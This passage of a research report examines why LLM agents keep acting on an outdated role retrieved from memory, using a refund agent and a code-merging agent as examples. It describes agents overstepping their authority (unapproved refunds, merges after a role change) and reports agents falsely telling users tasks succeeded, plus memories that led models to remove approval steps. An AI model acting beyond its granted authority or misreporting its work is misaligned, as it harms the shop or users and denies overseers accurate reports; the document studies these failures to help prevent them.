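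For 104 of the 661 questions, the store held an outdated record that would make the answer wrong. Retrieving that record with its label, such as "superseded", would warn the agent not to rely on it. An ordinary top-five search returned 54 of the 104 records (52 percent). A search that also fetched inactive records for any superseded attribute whose name matched the question returned 85 (82 percent), and added less than half a record per question on average. Retrieving a similar number of extra records by similarity alone raised the share only from 52 to 54 percent.

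Preferring the newest record for each attribute did much worse. It found 23 percent of the outdated records overall and none of the 26 that involved a cancelled plan. In those cases, the cancellation was not the newest record of the attribute it cancelled.

Marking one record as superseded does not mark the copies of it. Of 89 search results that Mullick and Tüzün could check, 35 contained the outdated statement in another record still marked active. They used only synthetic memory stores and scored what the agent could see, not what it then did. A role would also be harder to label than a trip, because its records are more scattered. An operator could mark an attribute called "refund_authority" as superseded, but most records of the refund agent's old role would be filed under customers, parcels and couriers.

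### Time decay and date filters

A search can also count a record's age from its date, whatever use the agent has made of it since. The current version of OpenClaw multiplies relevance by a decay factor and an importance factor. Dated daily notes lose half their weight every 30 days, and retrieving them does not restart the clock. Here is how this could work for the refund agent on 4 May, with invented relevance scores and equal importance:

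| Record | Relevance | Decay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily note of a refund, 9 March | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Daily note of a refund, 28 April | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Daily note of the new role, 1 May | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| MEMORY.md: "Refund late parcels straight away." | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The decay pushes the March note well below the note about the new role, but it has little effect on the note from 28 April. Waiting won't change this, because the 28 April note and the note about the new role lose weight at the same rate, which keeps the ratio between their scores constant. With these relevance scores, any refund note from roughly the last 20 days of the old role will always outrank the note about the new one. Notes from later work can outrank those refund notes, but only if the agent does that work in its new role.

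The entry in MEMORY.md comes first because OpenClaw exempts that file and undated notes from decay. Frequent use doesn't reset a daily note's age, but it makes OpenClaw more likely to promote the note's content to a file that is exempt from decay.

The decay has other limits. OpenClaw applies its minimum score before the decay, so an old note with few competitors can still come back. It dates archived transcripts by the file's last modification, so an edit to an archive, like the clean-up of Lisa's files, could make an old conversation count as new. Decay was also off by default in the June 2026 version, so an agent running an older installation may not use it.

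StaleBench shows that ranking by date can help a great deal with simple facts. When Murshed took the two most similar results and put the newer one first, the share of questions with the current version on top rose from 46.4 to 92.5 percent. Adding a recency term to the score instead raised it to 78.4 percent. But with either method, the top five results still contained both a current and an outdated version for more than nine questions in ten. Reordering also depends on correct dates, and it worked less well for the facts that had changed most often.

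A date filter removes old records from the results. Elastic lets developers restrict a search by date, so the refund agent's operator could exclude everything before 1 May. That would hide the logs from March and April, and the agent would lose much the same useful knowledge as if the operator had deleted them. It would not hide the record of the refund that the agent wrongly issued on 4 May, or a summary written in June from conversations in March. The date shows when the agent or harness wrote a record, which may be long after the role it describes has ended.

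## Why a model follows an outdated statement when the current one is in view

Retrieval often returns an outdated record together with the current one, as it did in StaleBench. The model sometimes follows the outdated record even when it is instructed to treat newer statements as replacements. Most experiments on this behavior use facts or preferences rather than roles.

### Adding one obsolete statement

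*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm a single outdated statement does. It uses 100 questions about a history of 455 numbered statements, with higher numbers marking newer statements. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer is Thomas Kyd. For 74 of the questions, the history contains one older statement that conflicts with the current one.

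For each of these 74 questions, they built two contexts of four statements. One held the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete statement took the place of one unrelated statement. The prompt was the same for both, and told the model to use only the statements supplied and to treat higher-numbered ones as replacements. They tested two open models from Alibaba, with 7 and 14 billion parameters:

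| Model | Accuracy without the obsolete statement | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% (74 of 74) | 44.6% (33 of 74) |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% (74 of 74) | 87.8% (65 of 74) |

In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the outdated value. The two contexts were nearly the same length, so length can't explain the difference.

In another test, Poikarayil and colleagues used keyword search to choose the statements and varied how much retrieved text Qwen2.5-7B received, from about four statements to about 34. They measured the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

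| Retrieved text | All 100 questions | 74 with an obsolete statement | 26 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 tokens | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

The context always included the current statement and, where one existed, the obsolete statement, even at 64 tokens. With a history about five times as long, accuracy fell from 69 percent at 64 tokens to 58 percent at 512. The extra text seems to have made it harder for the model to choose between the two statements, since it did not introduce the obsolete one. An operator might retrieve more records so that the context is more likely to include a note about the new role, but these results suggest that the model could then be less likely to act on the note.

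Poikarayil and colleagues caution that the obsolete values often matched world knowledge, while the updates contradicted it. In the benchmark, the capital of France changes from Paris to Harare and the official language of Japan from Japanese to Swedish. Without any of the statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered none of the 74 questions correctly, but it answered 19 of the other 26. When it answered "Paris", its training may have influenced the answer as much as the old statement did. Testing unfamiliar names, or reversing the order of the statements for some questions, would separate the influence of training from that of the old statement.

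An agent's training contains nothing about whether a particular shop lets it approve refunds, so an old role may have a weaker influence than "Paris" did. Both models are also small by current standards, and Qwen3-14B ran with its reasoning mode off.

The prompt also affects how often a model follows an obsolete statement. An earlier version encouraged Qwen2.5-7B to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. With the obsolete statement present, the model gave the obsolete value for 27 of the 74 questions instead of 41, but it answered "UNKNOWN" for 38 and was right on only nine. Without the obsolete statement, it still answered "UNKNOWN" for 34. An agent with similar instructions might issue fewer wrong refunds, but it would also stop to ask about many cases it could have handled.

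### Proactive interference

Psychologists call it proactive interference when something a person learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer. Someone who has just changed their phone number may keep giving the old one. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) showed a similar effect in language models. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each key received between 3 and 400 successive values, with the updates to different keys mixed together. The value of "visual art" might change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape. The model then had to report the latest value of every key.

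Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so early updates reduced it more than the same number of later ones. With few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the correct one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and eventually included values that had never appeared in it.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed and varied only how many keys the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when it tracked two keys, but it was right less than 5 percent of the time when it tracked all 46.

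An instruction late in the stream to forget all previous updates to a key barely helped, raising accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction. Asking a model to work out where the answer would be didn't help either, even when it correctly replied that the answer was at the end.

Wang and Sun got better results with a fake break between tasks, an exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave some, and the user announced a new set of updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45.

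In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used similar streams to test how well 39 models recalled the first and latest values of each key. With three values per key, the models averaged about 94 percent on both. With 300, they averaged 25 percent on the first value and 3 percent on the latest. Across the whole range of tests, every model did better on the first value. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, with new information displacing old.

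The gap between first and latest values varied widely across models. On a score that combines accuracy at all levels and has a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 got 178 for first values and 170 for latest values. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, got 186 and 22. Wang and Sun found that larger models cope better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no clear relationship between size and performance on latest values. They suggest that this is partly because they tested more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time.

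Chattaraj and Raj also classified 9,753 errors on latest values. The model gave an earlier value of the same key in 56.1 percent of them, no value in 42.5 percent, and a value that had never appeared in only 0.2 percent. Across both questions, more than 97 percent of errors came without any sign of uncertainty, so an operator shouldn't expect an agent to sound unsure when it acts on an outdated role.

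No operator changes an agent's role 300 times, and the models were usually right when each key had only three values. But each old value in these streams was different, whereas Lisa's thirty session files all showed the same old role, so the tests don't measure what happens when one outdated value appears thirty times and its replacement once.

### What happens inside the model

A model might give an old value because it has lost the current one, or because it still has the current one but doesn't use it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Changes* by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and applying it to dialogues in which the model had answered with an outdated preference. The probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3 to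 7 percent when the labels were shuffled as a control. The models therefore still had the current value in some form when they gave the old one.

Guo and colleagues then examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the text influences the next word. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention going to old values rather than current ones was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value than when it answered correctly. This could have been a side effect of the error, so they also intervened in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. Removing the attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that most favoured old values corrected 38.4 percent of the errors, compared with 8.7 percent when they removed random heads from the same layers.

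They explain the result with a simplified model in which the chance of copying a statement equals its share of the attention. Suppose the current statement has attention score s and each of k old statements has score s′. The current statement's share is then

P(current) = exp(s / T) / (exp(s / T) + k × exp(s′ / T))

where T determines how strongly attention favours higher scores. If all the scores are equal, this becomes 1 / (k + 1). The current statement gets half the attention against one old statement, a fifth against four and about 3 percent against thirty. Real models have many layers and do more than copy, so these figures don't predict how often Lisa would act as manager. They do show how several old records can outweigh the current role description when none of them outweighs it alone.

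The position of an old statement also matters. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for a user's current preference in 200 dialogues per condition. When the conversation mentioned the old preference again near the question, the model gave it as the answer in 75.5 to 94.5 percent of cases, depending on the condition, compared with 16 percent in one condition without the repeat. Some of these answers were understandable, since a user who mentions an old preference again may have gone back to it. But when the later mention explicitly described the preference as an earlier choice, the model still gave it in 25.5 percent of cases.

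In a separate test with the same messages in both conditions, moving such a mention closer to the question raised the rate from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4o, however, gave no old values in either condition.

Retrieval can put an old role record near the end of the context, just before the model acts, because that is where a search tool's output goes. The current role description is usually at the start. An old record about refunds can therefore be much closer to the agent's decision than the instruction to leave refunds to Dana.

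Stronger models do much better when an update is clear. Guo and colleagues gave each of four reasoning models 96 prompts about purchasing and scheduling decisions with revised constraints. Each model chose the best action on 88 to 95 of them. The rest were invalid outputs, truncated responses or technical failures, and no model based a decision on the old constraints.

In harder tests, models had to work out the current state of a warehouse or a software release from logs of 2,048 operations. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine responses hitting the output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the current state directly. Piecing together a role from months of notes is more like working from the logs, while reading a clear statement of the role in SOUL.md is more like being given the current state.

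### Stated and implied changes

People often mention a change without saying which earlier statement it replaces. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds its 400 scenarios around such changes. Some changes concern one attribute directly. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. Other changes affect something else indirectly, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan around it.

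Chao and colleagues surrounded the two messages with unrelated conversations, producing histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They gave most of the models the full history and shortened it for models with less room, always keeping both the old and the new message. They then asked three kinds of question:

- **A direct question about the old state**, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- **A request that assumes the old state**, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
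- **An ordinary request that depends on the current state**, such as a commuting plan for this week.

Another model judged the answers, and agreed with human judges 95.8 percent of the time. The table gives accuracy for some of the systems, with the kind of change in brackets:

| Question | Gemini-3.1-pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini with LightMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the old state (direct) | 92.0% | 76.0% | 35.0% | 52.5% |
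| Assumes the old state (direct) | 30.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary request (direct) | 71.0% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 23.5% |
| About the old state (indirect) | 69.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% | 21.5% |
| Assumes the old state (indirect) | 14.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary request (indirect) | 55.0% | 23.0% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| **Overall** | **55.2%** | **31.3%** | **15.7%** | **17.8%** |

Gemini-3.1-pro scored highest among the existing systems, though a prototype from Chao and colleagues that marks outdated memories as they arise did better. Indirect changes were harder than direct ones for almost every system. Most of the stronger models also did worse on ordinary requests than on direct questions about the old state. Qwen3.5-27B recognised a direct change 76 percent of the time, but took it into account in only 39 percent of ordinary requests.

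With LightMem, a memory system that retrieves records for the model, many errors occurred after retrieval. The system retrieved the new evidence for 67.8 percent of ordinary requests, but the answer was still wrong in 78.6 percent of those cases. Chao and colleagues found that correct answers in the Qwen3.5 models tended to come with relatively more attention to the new conversation than to the old one, though they measured only a correlation. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with stated changes.

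A new role description may state only part of what has changed and leave the model to infer the rest. The refund agent's new description is "You draft refund recommendations for Dana to approve." The model has to infer from this that the agent may no longer issue refunds, and then that the saved procedure for late parcels is out of date because one of its steps is to issue a refund. Lisa's new files were more explicit, with a ban on assigning tasks to the Claudes, but they may not have covered every habit that came with being a manager.

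### Requests that assume the old state

Every model in *STALE* did badly when a request was based on the old state. Gemini-3.1-pro recognised 92 percent of direct changes when asked about them, but rejected the outdated assumption in only 30 percent of requests that relied on it.

One likely reason is that the request repeats the old state at the very end of the context, where Guo and colleagues found that repetition does the most harm. Requests that assume the old state also make retrieval favor the old evidence, which was LightMem's top result for 84.5 percent of them, compared with 25.5 percent of ordinary requests. But models that received the whole history also failed, so retrieval can't be the only cause.

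The request also gives the model a task that may not require checking which statement is current. A model can write a good bike maintenance plan, for example, without considering whether the user still rides. *PRAGMA* (2026) tested requests based on mistaken assumptions about earlier conversations. Warning the model that the user's assumption might be wrong greatly improved how well the replies fitted the history, often to nearly perfect. This suggests that models can often notice the conflict when prompted to look for it. They still had trouble finding the right part of the conversation and using it in the reply.

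An agent whose role has changed will receive many requests that assume it still has the old one. A customer may write, "You refunded my last late parcel, so please refund this one." Claude 1 may send Lisa a draft "for your approval", especially if its own memory still lists Lisa as the manager. But neither a customer nor another agent has the authority to decide the role. In *STALE*, the assumption was about the user's own life, and a model has good reason to believe the user about that. A model might more readily reject a customer's assumption about what the agent is allowed to do, but these benchmarks don't test that.

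### Recognising the right action and taking it

A model can identify the right response and still write a different one. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that models usually chose a reply that suited the state of the user's preferences when given a list, but did much worse when writing their own. The gap was more than 35 percent when a preference was uncertain or the user had revised it. The written replies tended to follow the user's earlier preferences.

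The question format can also hide how often a model errs by using outdated information. On another set of changing preferences, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate with multiple-choice questions as with free answers, but the old preference accounted for 82.1 percent of its wrong free answers and only 29.4 percent of its wrong multiple-choice answers. An agent may therefore answer correctly when an operator checks its new role by asking "Who approves refunds?" but still issue the next refund itself.

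Behavior learned in training can also compete with the current instruction. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether personal assistants follow a user's preferences about how the assistant works. Models had more trouble applying preferences about what the assistant does, such as whether it asks before acting, than preferences about how a reply reads. Some errors remained even when the model received exactly the right preference. In one set of comparisons, all eight of those errors matched what the model did without memory.

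This matters for roles because a role mostly describes what an agent does. If the refund agent tends to solve a customer's problem the fastest way, it may issue refunds even without an old record in its context. Records from March and April would then add to that existing tendency.

### A lower bound on the harm

The calculation in the first section multiplied the chance that an old record reaches the context by the chance that the model follows it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, a paper about revoking outdated memories, use the same two quantities to prove a lower bound on the harm from keeping an old value:

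L(keep) − L(revoke) ≥ q × η × Δ

L(keep) is the expected loss when the old value stays available to retrieval, and L(revoke) is the expected loss when it doesn't. q is the probability that the old value reaches the context beside the current one, and η is the probability that the model then follows the old value. Δ is the extra loss each time it does. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, Δ is 1, and keeping the old value raises the error rate by at least q × η.

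The old value reaches the context in a share q of cases, and the model follows it in a share η of those, giving a wrong answer that it would have avoided by using the current value. Removing the old value never makes a correct answer wrong, because a newer value has replaced it.

The swap experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues supplies two values for η. Qwen2.5-7B followed the obsolete statement for 41 of 74 questions and Qwen3-14B for 9 of 74. If retrieval exposes the model to an outdated record 90 percent of the time, roughly the rate in StaleBench, the bound works out as follows:

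| Model | Exposure (q) | Following (η) | Extra error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

With the same memory store, Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker model, makes over four times as many extra errors as the stronger one. To bring it down to the stronger model's level through retrieval alone, an operator would have to cut its exposure from 90 to about 20 percent. That could be difficult for a role with as many old records as Lisa's.

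The bound assumes that the model would use the current value correctly if the old value were absent. That was true in the swap experiment, where both models scored 100 percent without the old value. On a harder task, a model would get some answers wrong even without the old value, so revoking it would help less. The table also combines an exposure rate from one benchmark with following rates from another, so it illustrates the calculation and doesn't predict how a particular agent will behave.

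Zhou and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that memory is worse than no memory when q × η is greater than b, the benefit from records that are still current. If b were 0.20 (an invented figure), memory would hurt Qwen2.5-7B on balance but still help Qwen3-14B.

For the refund agent, Δ depends on what each mistake costs. Dana would probably have approved many of the refunds the agent issues without permission, and those cost the shop little. But she might have refused the $310 refund on 4 May.

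### How roles differ from facts and preferences

A current role should be easier to follow than a current fact. It is usually in the system prompt and is written as an instruction, whereas the old and new facts in the swap experiment were entries in the same list, with only their numbers to show which was newer. An agent's role also changes rarely, so there are few earlier versions the model could follow instead. A strong model with a clearly written role probably follows an outdated one at a rate well below the 55 percent of Qwen2.5-7B.

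Roles are also harder to handle because most records of an old role don't contradict the new description. A March entry such as "Refunded $140, late parcel, within my limit" is still an accurate record of what happened. An instruction to trust the newer of two conflicting statements doesn't help here, because the agent may not detect a conflict. It may also copy the refund as an example of how to handle late parcels, without treating the record as a statement about its role.

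## How records of past behaviour teach the old role

An old role can persist in an agent's memory even if no record describes it. When a model handles a new complaint, the refund agent's log from 9 March serves as a worked example to copy.

A record can convey a role through a role statement, which describes the role ("You approve refunds of up to $200"), or a role example, which shows the agent acting in it, as the March log does. An operator can replace a role statement or contradict it with a newer one, but a role example remains a true record of what the agent did.

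Searching for old titles finds only records that name the old role. Martin's final check of Lisa's files could catch "Standard-Bearer", but it would miss a session in which Lisa acted in that role without naming it, for example by writing "Send me the draft by noon and I'll go through it." Replacing the title with "Teammate" in a transcript that still shows Lisa handing out work could even create a misleading example of a teammate who manages the others.

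### Experience-following

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its context without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. If the context contains four complaints that each ended in a refund, the model is likely to refund the fifth. Many agent harnesses use this deliberately by saving each finished task with the agent's actions, then retrieving the most similar ones as demonstrations for a new task.

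Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how closely agents copy these demonstrations. They found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, and named this experience-following. They used three agents, most of the time with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

| Agent | Task | Records retrieved | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of outputs |
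|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Write code that answers questions about health records | 4 | Cosine similarity of the questions' embeddings | Score from a code plagiarism detector |
| AgentDriver | Plan a car's path for the next few seconds | 1 | Closeness of the two cars' situations | Closeness of two paths |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identify attacks in network traffic | 3 | Average relative difference between traffic features | Similarity of the answers' embeddings |

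The plagiarism score is the most direct of these measures because it compares the agent's new code with the code in the best-matching record. The driving measure is harder to interpret because the paper's appendix describes it as comparing the agent's path with the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

Xiong and colleagues describe the correlation between input and output similarity as strong, but they show it mainly in plots of running averages and give no coefficient. Two running averages that both rise as the memory fills can look strongly correlated even if the correlation across individual tasks is weak. The pattern did appear in all three agents, and it also appeared in AgentDriver with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

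Copying an old output helps only if that output was good. To test this, they gave each agent a small starting memory and varied which finished tasks it could add. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent got right:

| What the agent added to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
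| Tasks that a model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver performed worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved records but replaced the path in each record with the correct one. The agent did better with the corrected records from the start. When it saved everything, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected runs widened as it worked, because each bad path led to another, which the agent also saved. The researchers call this error propagation.

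Checking each task before saving it wouldn't keep an old role out of memory. The refund on 9 March was correct under the role the agent had then, so it would have passed even the strictest check. In the published version of the paper (2026), Xiong and colleagues note that records of seemingly correct work can still mislead an agent later. In the 2025 experiments, deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results helped when the judgement of those results was reliable, but the agent has already acted on such records by the time they are deleted.

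### When the tool changes and the experience doesn't

An approval from March was right when it was recorded and became wrong through a later change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) created this situation with tools instead of roles. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for event participants is called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. In the task list, priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

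The changes were silent. If an agent put the participants in the old field, the calendar ignored the field, stored an event with no participants and returned the same response as for a correct request. The agent could always look up the current documentation or read back what the service had stored.

Each of six models first completed a task itself, then received a second task of the same kind in the same conversation. The service was either unchanged, so the agent's experience was still valid, or it had switched to the other version. A third group did only the second task. In some tests, the documentation gave the range of a number, such as 1 to 4, but not its meaning. In those tests, the first request explained the meaning and the second did not.

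The last two columns show how often agents searched the documentation before their first attempt to change anything:

| Documentation | Success, no experience | Success, valid experience | Success, outdated experience | Lookups, no experience | Lookups, outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |
| Complete, new field or value also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |
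| Complete, new field or value only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
| Complete, number with a new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |

When the documentation was incomplete, experience greatly helped or hurt the agents, depending on whether it was still valid. Agents without experience had to guess how months were numbered. They were always right when January was month 1, but only 40 percent of the time when it was month 0. Agents with valid experience could find the correct numbering there, while those with outdated experience all used the old numbering on their first attempt.

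The results with complete documentation are more surprising because the right answer was available. In the second row, agents with outdated experience often wrote "attendees" even though the tool definition in their context listed "guests". One run of GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field but kept using it: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

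When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience failed 348 runs, and in 347 of them they told the user that the task was done. In their reasoning, they referred to the earlier task about as often when their experience was outdated (25 percent of runs) as when it was valid (24 percent), so the reasoning gave little warning of failure and no sign that they could tell outdated experience from valid experience.

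Success rates varied widely across the six models. With complete documentation and a tool definition that listed the current fields, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded every time despite its outdated experience, while MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 5 percent of runs. Qwen3.8-Flash usually made the same first mistake as the others, but it read back the stored result after every attempt and corrected the mistake. Across all models, 94 of the 97 runs that used the old form and then read back the result succeeded.

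### From conversation to retrieved memory

In those tests, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also stored the experience in other ways and gave the agents tasks they could rarely complete without it. For example, the first request named two people as the user's review panel, and the second asked for a meeting "with my review panel".

| Where the experience was | Success, valid experience | Success, outdated experience |
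|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file in the system prompt | 99% | 72% |
| The three best-matching entries from that file | 96% | 76% |
| A saved script and a note | 91% | 61% |

The third row is the closest to an agent that retrieves old role records. Outdated experience caused a drop of 20 percentage points there, less than half the drop when the experience was in the conversation. Agents working from notes also searched the documentation more often, in 24 to 34 percent of runs compared with 2 percent. Xu and colleagues did not test why, but it may be because a note gives the model less to imitate than a full transcript of the earlier task.

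But a real agent usually has more than one earlier task to draw on. When the conversation contained three earlier tasks instead of one, success with outdated experience fell from 46 to 33 percent, and with ten, to 26 percent. Nobody tested whether more retrieved notes also lead to lower success. If they do, the months of refunds in the refund agent's memory would have an effect larger than the 20 points.

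Besides the call itself, agents can copy good habits from an old record. In another test, Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task by hand and ended it with a step that read back the stored result. Agents then read back their own results in 84 percent of runs, compared with 30 percent after a task they had done themselves, and their success with outdated experience rose from 46 to 88 percent. So a March log in which the refund agent checked its limit before paying would be less dangerous than one in which it paid at once.

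These experiments tested knowledge of tools, and the services changed without notice, whereas an operator who rewrites SOUL.md puts the new role in the context on every turn. That should help, but a current description isn't always enough, since some agents wrote "attendees" even when the description in their context said "guests". Xu and colleagues also found that announcing an update barely helped. And if the agent still has a payment tool, the tool would give no warning when the agent issues a refund it no longer has the authority for, just as their calendar gave none.

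### Habits that pass to another model

Moving an agent to a new model may not clear out an old role. The new model has never acted in that role, but it will read the old model's records. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one model takes over another's history. Their agents worked through sequences of related tasks, such as buying six compatible products on one budget, and the model changed partway through.

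They measured about 20 habits in the shopping tasks, including the length of search queries and how often the model mentioned the budget. For each habit, they calculated how far the new model had moved towards the old one:

shift = (v(X→Y) − v(Y)) / (v(X) − v(Y))

Here v(X) and v(Y) are the averages for the old model X and the new model Y when each works from its own history. v(X→Y) is the average for the new model when it continues from the old model's history. A shift of 0 means the new model kept its own habit, and a shift of 1 means it fully adopted the old model's.

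The table shows some of the results for two sizes of Qwen3.5, with 4 and 27 billion parameters:

| Shopping habit | Small model alone | Large model alone | Shift of large model with small model's history | Shift of small model with large model's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search query | 3.82 | 8.18 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Model calls that mention the budget | 46% | 60% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Model calls that mention checking something | 25% | 32% | 0.99 | 0.68 |
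| Sessions that repeat an identical query | 8% | 48% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Sessions that end without a purchase | 17% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.13 |

With the small model's history, the large model shortened its queries from about eight words to about four and a half. It also gave up without buying anything in roughly 14 percent of sessions, compared with 1 percent when it worked from its own history. The small model picked up the large model's longer queries but still often failed to buy anything. Habits commonly transferred, but some in other pairs of models barely changed or changed in the opposite direction.

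A weaker model's history contains more failures, but this is unlikely to explain most of the change in a new model's performance when it uses that history. Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures. The change in performance still closely followed the gap in ability between the two models, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.93 across all runs. The histories still differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that copied habits caused the change.

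Summaries passed on fewer habits than full transcripts. When the large model received summaries of the small model's sessions, the shift in query length fell from 0.85 to 0.46. When the small model received summaries of the large model's sessions, the shift disappeared. A summary mostly keeps what happened and drops how the model did it. This doesn't solve the refund agent's problem, because a summary like "The agent refunds customers for late parcels" leaves out the agent's style but still records the authority it used to have.

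Choi and colleagues studied habits, such as query length, that no instruction told the models to change. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the inherited records conflicted with an instruction. The system prompt told models to run a simulated stock portfolio for maximum profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to put the environment first. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted away from the profit goal and the newer models did not. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several moved further from the goal, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 returned to it.

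The effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over. When Menon and colleagues gave the models a user message that directly conflicted with the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the models most easily led by another model's history. An operator who tests only whether a model obeys its system prompt over a user's request could therefore miss its tendency to follow old records.

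### Memories that act like instructions

A record can affect an agent's actions even when the record is unrelated to the task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this with personal memories and professional tasks. In one scenario, the agent's memory contains a note that the user skims novels, and the agent has to choose how thoroughly to check data before merging a large product catalogue. An agent that picks "quick" instead of "comprehensive" has applied the user's reading habit to checking data.

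They wrote 105 such scenarios and ran eight models on each with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that reflected a bias, such as impatience or thrift. For each scenario, they listed the settings that mattered for safety, security or performance. The degradation rate is the share of those settings for which the model chose a worse value than it did without memories. Across the models, the rate ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones.

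These rates are worst cases because a language model rewrote each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. The rates don't measure how often ordinary memories cause drift.

Some of the effect came from shared words. A memory that mentions "economy" class flights can push a model towards an "economy" setting in an unrelated tool. To see how much this mattered, Dabas and colleagues moved each set of biased memories to another scenario where it shared no terms with the request or the possible settings. The effect was 85 percent of its original size in Gemini-3.1-Pro and 41 percent in GPT-5.4. An old role record may therefore affect tasks unlike the one it describes, if the agent retrieves it.

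They also examined Llama-3.3-70B's internal activations as it chose a setting. Biased memories moved the activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be impatient or thrifty. When they pushed the activations the other way, the model returned to the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. This is good evidence that the model treated a description of the user almost as an order.

The drift persisted when three memory systems, including Mem0, handled storing and retrieving the memories. The systems often dropped the personal context, so a remark about novels became a general preference for speed. The refund agent's reflection about refunding at once lost its context in the same way. Dabas and colleagues used one of the five biases, self-reliance, to push models into removing approval steps. These memories were facts about a user, though, and an agent's own past approvals might have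 a stronger or weaker effect.

### From approver to reviewer

Suppose a software company has an agent that approves code changes and merges them into the product. In June, the company limits it to reviewing but leaves the merge tool in place. The new role description reads "You comment on code changes. Priya approves and merges them." A developer then submits a fix to the payment page, and the agent's search returns records of four earlier fixes to the same page, each ending with "Tests pass, approved and merged." The agent reads the code, runs the tests and merges the change.

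No published experiment follows this whole sequence. The table separates what researchers have tested from what the example assumes:

| Step | What researchers have tested | What the example assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns old approvals | Similarity search often ranks an outdated fact first (StaleBench) | Old approvals outrank any note about the new role |
| The agent copies their ending | Agents copy outputs from similar tasks and reuse outdated tool calls | They do so when the system prompt gives a different role |
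| The merge succeeds and the agent reports the task as done | Agents report success after a silent tool change | They also report success after exceeding their authority |
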